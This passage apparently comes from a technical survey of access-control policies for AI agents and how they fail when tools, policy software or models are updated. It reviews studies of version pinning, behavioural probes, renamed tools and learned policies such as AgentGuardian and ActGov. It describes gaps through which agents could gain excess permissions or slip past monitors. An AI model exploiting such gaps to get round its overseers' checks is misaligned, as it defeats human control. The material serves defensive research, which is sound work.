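To compare their method with simpler policies, Kim and Kang used two calls approved under 1.4.0. One included `private: true` and the other omitted the field. They retired 1.4.0, offered 1.3.0 as the replacement, and ran each call three times under each policy.

| Policy | Explicitly private | Field omitted | Public effects | Calls to write and approve again |
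|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact pinning to 1.4.0 | 0 of 3 ran | 0 of 3 ran | 0 | 6 |
| Refuse the whole replacement release | 0 of 3 ran | 0 of 3 ran | 0 | 6 |
| Approve the whole replacement release | 3 of 3 ran | 3 of 3 ran | 3 | 0 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 3 ran | 0 of 3 ran | 0 | 3 |

The test used only two calls, repeated three times, so it shows that the method can tell a safe call from an unsafe one, but not how often that matters. Exact pinning was just as safe but required three more approvals. A small team whose approvals take seconds could reasonably choose exact pinning. The more elaborate method is more useful when a call has waited for hours in a long workflow that somebody would otherwise have to restart.

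The approach also needs a gateway, a registry of versions and people to write profiles. On one machine, the extra checks took well under a millisecond. In a test with three cloud machines, they added about 10 milliseconds to a single call, and throughput fell to 62.7% of the unprotected level when handling 32 requests at a time.

Kim and Kang also tested how well the profiles work after updates. They ran four profiles, for the GitHub, Azure, Git and DBHub servers, on eight releases each. The profiles handled 29 of the 32 releases without release-specific changes. In the other three, all DBHub releases, the developers had moved the relevant code to other modules, so the analysis stopped and flagged the release for human review.

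For GitHub and Azure, the researchers built the profiles from two releases each, froze them, and then tested them on 16 others. All 16 results agreed with a separately written check. But the releases surround known changes in behaviour, so 29 out of 32 is not an estimate for updates in general. The three DBHub releases show that a harmless reorganisation of the code can break these profiles, as it can GoLeash's package policies, although a profile that stops at unfamiliar code leaves the decision to a reviewer.

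### Approvals that outlive the code

Most agent software doesn't tie an approval to a specific version of a tool. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined seven agent frameworks, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that permissions could persist after a tool's code changed. They call this the tool update gap. They argue that an approval should apply to the implementation somebody examined, and that any change to the code should cancel it.

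The usual way to detect such a change is a hash, a short value computed from a file. ETDI, a scheme that Kim and Kang compare with their own, stores the version and hash of the approved tool definition and requires a new approval when the definition changes. This would detect GitHub's new default, which appears in the tool's description. It would not detect a change like those in the Git and DBHub servers if the developers changed neither the definition nor its version number. A hash of the code would detect all three changes, but it would also require a new approval after every harmless correction.

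The official MCP registry, a public list of servers, gives some idea of how often approvals would lapse. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) compared 120 copies of the registry spanning 88.6 days in the spring and summer of 2026 and covering 19,099 servers. Within 30 days, 11.9% of the entries changed in some way, and 3.3% changed their description. For an agent with 20 typical servers, that would mean about 2.4 changed entries a month, about 0.7 of them with changed descriptions (20 · 0.119 and 20 · 0.033).

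These numbers are for the registry's text, which includes a description of up to 100 characters. Bharti did not observe the tools' own descriptions or their code, so a policy that hashes the code might have to prompt more often.

Bharti found that watching only the servers that change a lot is a poor way to catch changed descriptions. Rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes would have caught only about a fifth of the already known servers whose description changed next. Few servers had changed their description before, so there was little history to base predictions on. Bharti recommends rechecking a server whenever its hash changes and regularly checking the whole registry.

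Another way to reduce the work is to let small changes through. Kan and colleagues tried a gate that compares the old and new files and rejects an update if they differ too much. A threshold strict enough to stop all three harmful updates in their test also rejected 22 of 40 legitimate ones, including every update that added a feature. All the updates started from the same 808-byte file, in which any new feature is a large change, so the gate might reject a smaller share of legitimate updates to bigger programs. But the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. GitHub, for example, reversed the visibility of new repositories by changing one default value.

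### Drift at an unchanged version number

Tools can also change without a new version number. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a check that examines a tool's answers instead of its code. While the tool is trusted, an administrator records its answers to a set of valid test calls, called probes. The check later repeats some of the probes and measures how much the answers differ, from 0 for no difference to 1 for the largest possible difference. It ignores fields that are known to vary, such as timestamps. The recorded answers serve as a learned profile of the tool, which must be relearned when a legitimate update changes the tool's answers.

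To find out how stable real tools are, the researchers ran 16 published MCP servers at fixed versions and recorded the answers of 59 tools. They sent each probe three times to measure the tool's normal variation, and called only tools that read data. They then repeated the same probes eleven times over 77 days. The recorded version of every server stayed the same throughout, but seven tools moved beyond their normal variation:

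- Three belonged to a weather server and returned new weather data.
- One recommends pages from the documentation of Amazon's cloud service. Its distance from the first recording was 0.10 after a day, 0.54 after 22 days and 1.00 after 55 days. Two other tools on the same server didn't move. The researchers suspect the online service behind the tool but found no specific cause.
- Three changed when the researchers reinstalled their servers at the same versions. The servers depend on a library that checks arguments, and they accept a range of versions of it. After the reinstallation, its error messages had a different form.

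The count leaves out three more tools whose answers changed because of the researchers' own test equipment.

None of the seven changes looked malicious, and weather data is supposed to change, so the figure of seven in 59 does not measure how often updates are dangerous. The reinstalled tools matter most for pinning because their version numbers covered the servers but not the libraries. A hash that included every library would have revealed that change, but no hash of local files could have revealed the change in the documentation tool if, as the researchers suspect, it happened on someone else's computer.

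Probes have limits too. If a change affects a share φ of possible inputs and the check draws m probes at random, the chance of noticing it is

1 − (1 − φ)^m

Eight probes have about a 94% chance of detecting a change that affects 30% of inputs, and Chen and colleagues measured 93% on a live tool. If a change affects only 5% of inputs, the chance is about 81% even with 32 probes.

The formula also assumes that the probes can reach the changed behaviour. In one experiment, an agent worked on 16 tasks with tools that the researchers had altered to return some wrong values. The check reduced wrong results from 93 to 20 and affected tasks from 15 to nine. The remaining wrong results came from two tools. One computes with stored tables of numbers, but the probes referred to tables that didn't exist, so the original and altered versions returned the same error.

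Probing create_repository would create repositories, so an administrator would need a test account. One of the probes would have to omit the private field.

The table shows which changes each kind of approval would detect. The entries follow from how the checks work, and nobody has tested all the combinations.

| Approval applies to | GitHub's new default | Git or DBHub fix, same description | New library after reinstallation | Change in a remote service |
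|---|---|---|---|---|
| tool name and arguments | no | no | no | no |
| hash of the tool's description | yes | no | no | no |
| version number of the server | yes | yes | no | no |
| hash of the code and all its libraries | yes | yes | yes | no |
| recorded answers | if a probe omits the field | if a probe triggers it | if it changes an answer | if it changes an answer |

### Renamed tools

Updates also cause ordinary false denials, most simply when a developer renames a tool. In October 2025, GitHub (2025) merged get_pull_request and several related tools into pull_request_read, which has a method argument for choosing the operation. Two weeks later, it merged its tools for reviewing pull requests in the same way. An allow rule for get_pull_request doesn't match the new name, so the agent has to ask for permission or do without the tool.

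A deny rule that contains the old name no longer matches anything, so the agent can use the renamed tool unless another rule stops it. KDE's screen locker had the same problem when its filter forbade open but not openat. Since June 2026, Claude Code has warned users at startup about deny rules that name an unknown tool, according to a copy of its change log in Matins (2026).

Users can also restrict GitHub's server to a list of tool names, an option that GitHub (2025) extended to its remote server in December. A rename would break these lists too, so GitHub's *Tool Renaming Guide* tells developers to add each old name to a table of aliases. A user who listed get_issue then gets issue_read without editing anything.

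An alias prevents the false denial, but it can grant more than the user originally chose if the new tool combines several operations. Keeping the old limit would require a rule on the method argument. Aliases apply only to the server's own configuration, so a rule in the agent's software that names get_issue would still need editing.

For automated workflows, GitHub recommends permitting whole toolsets, such as all the tools for issues or pull requests, because toolset names stay the same when individual tools change. New tools join a toolset automatically. An administrator who follows this advice will see fewer false denials but may give the agent tools that nobody on the team has reviewed. systemd's groups of system calls have the same drawback, although a new system call that opens files is likely to be more predictable than a new tool that edits a project.

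### Updates to the software that reads the policy

An application, rather than the kernel, interprets a coding agent's rules. That application is updated every few days, and an update can change what an existing rule means.

In July 2026, version 2.1.214 of Claude Code changed which files the rule `Edit(src/**)` covers. Classmethod (2026), a site for software developers, warned that people with several projects in one repository might see more requests for approval, even with unchanged rules and files, and suggested writing `**/src/**` instead. Someone at the keyboard can approve the extra requests, but an agent working overnight may stop at the first one. Since November, Claude Code has had a setting that refuses calls needing approval and lets the agent continue, which turns each extra request into a false denial.

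Claude Code also learns rules from its user. When the user answers a request with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code adds an allow rule to the policy. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates* (2026) reports that Claude Code also offered this answer for MCP tools that always require the user's involvement, but the saved rule had no effect. The August update removed the option for those tools.

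The change log that Anthropic publishes contains more examples from the autumn of 2026:

- Claude Code's Monitor tool can watch a network connection. If the user has a rule to ask before every shell command, an allow rule for Monitor no longer prevents the question.
- Another program can run Claude Code and answer its permission requests. Claude Code now refuses an answer to the AskUserQuestion tool if it sets a certain undocumented field, so a program that relied on this field gets a denial.
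- When a cloud session moves to another machine and its deny and ask rules can't all move with it, Claude Code drops the session's allow rules. The user may then have to approve the same things again.

The last of these is sensible because it avoids running with allow rules whose exceptions have disappeared, though it causes some false denials.

Some updates in the same log loosen a policy instead. Since 9 November, tool calls by "mods" (extensions to Claude Code) no longer trigger a request for approval, even if the user has an ask rule for the tool. Deny rules still apply, so a user who had relied on ask rules to supervise a tool would have to replace them with deny rules to stop a mod from using it.

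In Aura, an agent system made by the software company Mezmo, the setting mcp_filter lists the MCP tools that an agent may use. Until 23 July 2026, an empty list permitted every tool. Mezmo (2026) changed it to permit none, because deleting the last entry had silently given an agent access to every tool. Agents whose configuration contained an empty list lost all their MCP tools with the update. Leaving the setting out still permits every tool.

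Google Cloud used to let organisations restrict their members to a list of MCP services. On 17 March 2026, it announced that this control was deprecated and would no longer work, and referred administrators to deny rules in its general access system. Around the same time, it stopped requiring administrators to enable MCP servers separately. An organisation that left its old list in place would see no error when the list stopped restricting anything.

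After every update, administrators can catch this kind of failure by trying a few calls that the policy should refuse, as KDE's tests did.

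## Agent policies after the model is replaced

An organisation may move an agent to a new model without changing its tools, which is like rewriting an ordinary program while keeping its libraries. The new model may do the same task with different tools, in a different order or with longer messages, and a policy learned from the old model's runs can block any of these. If legitimate behaviour is B(v, m), where m is the model, then the false denials after a change to m′ are B(v, m′) − L.

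### What AgentGuardian learns

The system that Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026) present in *AgentGuardian* learns an agent's policy much as Wan and colleagues learned their seccomp profiles. During a staging period, users give the agent ordinary tasks while a monitor logs the prompts, the model's reasoning and its output. AgentGuardian then builds a policy for each tool, which limits:

- **Tool order.** A graph joins one tool to another if the agent used them one after the other in some recorded run. The agent may follow only the paths in this graph.
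- **Arguments.** AgentGuardian groups similar calls and turns their arguments into text patterns, such as file names in a certain folder.
- **Measurements.** For each group, it notes the largest numbers of input and output tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), the longest idle and processing times, and the earliest and latest time of day.

If a call breaks a limit, AgentGuardian raises an alert and tells the model to stop, or in critical cases ends the run.

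One published rule requires a research agent to list the folder before it reads any files, and allows reading only between 07:33 and 20:25, with at most 124 output tokens. The last alternative in the rule's file pattern, as printed, accepts any text file below the current directory if its path contains no spaces, although Abaev and colleagues say the pattern restricts the agent to text files in two folders. The rule therefore grants surplus permissions even before any update.

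The researchers tested two applications. Knowledge Assistant researches a topic and e-mails a summary, and IT Support diagnoses computer faults. Each had 100 harmless inputs, 60 for learning the policy and 40 for testing it, plus ten inputs that should violate the policy. In one of these, the user complained of a slow computer and also asked the agent to list all users on the network. The agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-4.1.

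| Outcome | Knowledge Assistant | IT Support | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmless run falsely rejected | 5 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 10% |
| violating run accepted | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10% |
| harmless run failed through model error | 4 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 7.5% |

With only 20 violating runs, the true rate of false acceptance could plausibly be anywhere between 1% and 32%. Half of the false rejections came from inputs up to five times longer than expected or processing times up to ten times longer. The other half came from tool sequences that the recording had missed, and none came from the argument patterns.

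### Limits that describe the model

Those false rejections came from the parts of the policy that depend most on the model. The table gives hypothetical examples of how a new model could violate each kind of limit while doing the same task.

| Learned limit | Depends mainly on | How a new model could break it |
|---|---|---|
| tool order | the task and the model's planning | it opens a file without listing the folder first |
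| argument patterns | the task | it writes a file's full path instead of a relative one |
| output tokens | the model | it explains each step at greater length |
| input tokens | the task and the model | it splits the same text into more tokens |
| idle and processing time | the model and the computers it runs on | it reasons longer before each call |
| hours of use | the users | it doesn't |

In their evaluation, Abaev and colleagues allowed measurements up to twice the learned value, except for the hours of use. The limit for the file-reading rule is then 2 · 124 = 248 output tokens. Suppose the old model wrote a sentence or two before each call, and the new one writes out a plan and uses 300 tokens. The call is for the same file at the same point in the task, but 300 is about 2.4 times the learned value, so AgentGuardian denies it unless a rule from another group of recorded calls permits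 it. The learned processing time of 9.8 seconds likewise becomes a limit of 19.6 seconds, which a slower model that needs 25 seconds would exceed.

These measurements probably add little security. An attacker can get an agent to send a private file with a short call, and most of the violating inputs printed in the paper contain a wrong address, folder or command, which an argument pattern can catch however long the input is. An administrator who replaces the model could therefore switch off the token and time limits until new recordings are available, and keep enforcing the patterns and the tool order.

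### From gpt-4.1 to gpt-4o-mini

Abaev and colleagues repeated their evaluation with gpt-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. The number of harmless runs that failed because of model error rose from 4 to 24 for Knowledge Assistant and from 2 to 13 for IT Support. If they used the same 40 tests, more than half of Knowledge Assistant's harmless runs failed.

The experiment doesn't show that the policy stopped fitting when the model changed. The researchers attribute these failures to the model and count them separately from false rejections. For example, gpt-4.1 had invented file names or proposed irrelevant tools, and AgentGuardian was right to stop it. They don't report a false rejection rate for gpt-4o-mini. The replacement was also a weaker model, whereas organisations usually hope to install a better one.

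The paper also doesn't say clearly whether the agents kept the policy learned from gpt-4.1. Its conclusion mentions that smaller models' planning errors got into the recordings and led to worse policies, which suggests that the researchers learned a new policy from gpt-4o-mini's runs. If so, the result suggests that failed runs should stay out of the recording when a policy is relearned, because otherwise the policy will permit the model's mistakes.

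A model error can also be hard to tell from a false denial. If a new model calls a tool that the old one never used, the denial looks the same in the log whether the tool was irrelevant or a better way to do the job. Somebody has to find out whether the task would have succeeded if the call had been allowed.

### One policy on several models

No published experiment appears to have learned a policy from one version of a model and enforced it unchanged on the next. The closest evidence comes from comparisons of different models on the same tasks.

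In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) learned graphs of the order in which agents called tools, using runs of the same customer-service tasks by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They then replayed one model's runs on a graph learned from another's. On average, the graph covered 96.2% of a run's steps for airline tasks, 97.2% for retail and 99.0% for telecoms. Coverage was 100% when the graph came from the same model, and also for every model when the graph came from the pooled runs of all four.

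They conclude that the tools and tasks shape an agent's steps more than the model does. That seems right, but a graph used for enforcement has to cover every step of a run. In the airline tasks, an average of 3.8% of each run's steps were missing from the graph, so at least 3.8% of the runs must have contained an uncovered step. The share could be much higher. If each affected run had one uncovered step in 20, 76% of runs would be affected (0.038 / 0.05). The graphs also leave out arguments, message lengths and times, so a policy that included them would have more ways to fail.

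Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, did enforce one policy on several models. Their system drafts rules from tool descriptions, harmless tasks and records of successful attacks. A solver then searches for cases in which the rules would break a fixed safety requirement. The researchers froze the finished policy and applied it to four agents on AgentDyn, a set of 60 tasks in which agents must adapt to what they find. The table gives the share of tasks completed without an attack.

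| Model | No policy | With the policy | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-flash | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 65.0% | 61.7% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.7% | 43.3% | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 76.7% | 60.0% | 16.7 |

DeepSeek-v4-pro completed the most tasks without the policy, and its score fell the most when the policy was applied. On another benchmark, AgentDojo, the weakest model lost 4 points and the other three lost 12 to 14. A more capable model may find ways to reach a goal that the rules don't account for. If so, an upgrade could cause more false denials than a downgrade. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and four models are too few to establish it.

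Changing the tasks did far more damage than changing the model. With a policy made for AgentDojo, DeepSeek-v4-pro completed only 10% of the AgentDyn tasks. The change of model may have mattered less partly because ActGov's rules concern things like whether an argument came from an untrusted source, rather than how many words the model wrote.

### A new model under an old name

An administrator can postpone the problem by pinning the model, as long as the hosting company does not change the pinned version. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) warns that hosted models can change while their version and address stay the same, and recommends automatic tests that must pass before an application adopts a model update.

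*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a possible silent model update. In May 2026, eight runs with the dated model gpt-4o-2024-08-06 averaged 1.176 on a measure of how strongly an evaluator's preferences were coupled. Eight identical runs in June all gave exactly zero, so using the same dated model name did not guarantee the same behaviour. The paper describes a silent update as the only plausible explanation, but uniform zeros could also come from a fault elsewhere in the set-up.

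In *Recursive Governance*, Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose that when a new version of the model arrives, a bank should suspend the agent, discard its record of the agent's normal behaviour and make a new one. The riskiest agents would need at least 500 recorded runs, about eight times as many as AgentGuardian used per application. They have tried the framework only in a simulation. As with ordinary programs, starting again also loses rules for rare situations.

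### Revising the policy instead

Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, revise a policy step by step. Their system, CSAgent, has a language model write rules for each function of an application and each purpose a user might have. For example, an agent that is cleaning up temporary files may delete a file only if it is old and in a temporary folder. Developers then maintain the rules with the Policy Evolution Framework, which takes in:

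- patches or change logs, from which it writes, replaces or removes rules for the functions that changed;
- logs of requests for which the policy had no matching function or purpose;
- users' decisions to let a blocked action proceed, and their reports of actions that CSAgent should have blocked.

This list doesn't include a change of model. Its effects would reach the framework only through the logs and the users, after the new model had run into denials. Developers decide whether to adopt the changes the framework suggests, and they would need to be careful after a model change, because a burst of denials brings many confirmation requests. Gong and colleagues warn that people who see too many requests start approving them without thinking, and each careless approval then counts as evidence for a looser rule.

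In the paper's tests, 0.11% of simulated attacks on a command-line agent and 1.21% of those on a phone agent got past the first version of the policy. After one round of revision, none did. The paper doesn't report whether the revised policy blocked more legitimate work.

Revising the policy also avoids some differences that regenerating it from scratch would introduce even if the model had not changed. When Gong and colleagues had language models write rules for the same function several times, the results scored only about 0.76 for similarity, where 1 means identical, even at the least random setting. CSAgent uses another language model to work out the user's purpose while the agent runs. Replacing that model could change which rule applies to a request even if the agent itself stayed the same.

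Revising a policy can also cause regressions, which *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) defines as decisions that the old policy got right and the new one gets wrong. The system keeps a collection of correctly judged actions, uses a language model to propose rule changes, and weighs the failures each change fixes against the regressions it causes. A new rule takes effect only once enough evidence supports it. After the model is replaced, however, the collection consists of the old model's actions, so it can't reveal mistakes about actions that only the new model takes.

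### Lost workflows and excess permission

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, check revised policies for two separate faults: blocking a legitimate workflow and permitting something forbidden. Agenra is a policy language for permissions that an agent can use up, such as permission to send one e-mail. In one of the paper's examples, a single edit causes both faults.

An agent may delete file A once and file B once. Its policy lists a permission to delete B, then a permission to delete A, and each call uses up the first permission that fits. Someone then widens the first permission to cover either file.

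| Deletions attempted | Original policy | Widened policy |
|---|---|---|
| B, then A | both work | both work |
| A, then B | both work | B denied |
| A, then A again | second denied | both work |

In the second row, deleting A uses up the widened permission, and the one that remains doesn't cover B.

This kind of mistake could stay hidden until the organisation replaces the model. If the old model always deleted B first, nobody would notice the edit. A new model that starts with A would be denied, and the administrator would probably blame the new model. Failed attempts also use up permissions in Agenra, so a model whose calls fail more often may run out of them before it finishes the task.

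To find such faults, Agenra searches through possible sequences of calls up to a chosen length. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues systematically altered policies in 67 ways and sorted the results:

| Result of the alteration | Policies |
|---|---|
| excess permission | 5 |
| lost useful work | 22 |
| both | 2 |
| no change found | 31 |
| invalid, rejected before analysis | 7 |

Lost work was much more common than excess permission. However, the researchers made these alterations themselves, so the proportions may differ for administrators' mistakes. The search also checked only whether some useful sequence and some forbidden sequence existed. Some of the 31 policies may therefore have lost one of several ways to do a task.

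A stricter check tries to prove that a new policy permits every sequence of calls that the old one permitted. Of 51 revisions that the researchers wrote, it approved all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the other 30. An approved revision can still be unsafe. For example, raising a limit from one e-mail to two preserves every old sequence but also permits an unwanted second message.

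In trials on GitHub tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 at medium effort completed all 27 runs with Agenra and all 27 without it. The smaller Haiku 5.5 completed 18 of 27 either way, so the policy did not reduce the number of runs either model completed. But people wrote that policy for the tasks rather than deriving it from either model's behavior.

The proof compares two policies and does not account for a change in the agent's model. If the policy stays the same, it permits everything it did before, but it can still deny a sensible sequence that only the new model would choose. An administrator therefore also has to run the new model on real tasks under the old policy. If 40 such runs produce no false denials, the true rate of false denials is below about 3/40, or 7.5%, with 95% confidence, by the same rule of thumb used for Nginx's 100,000 requests.
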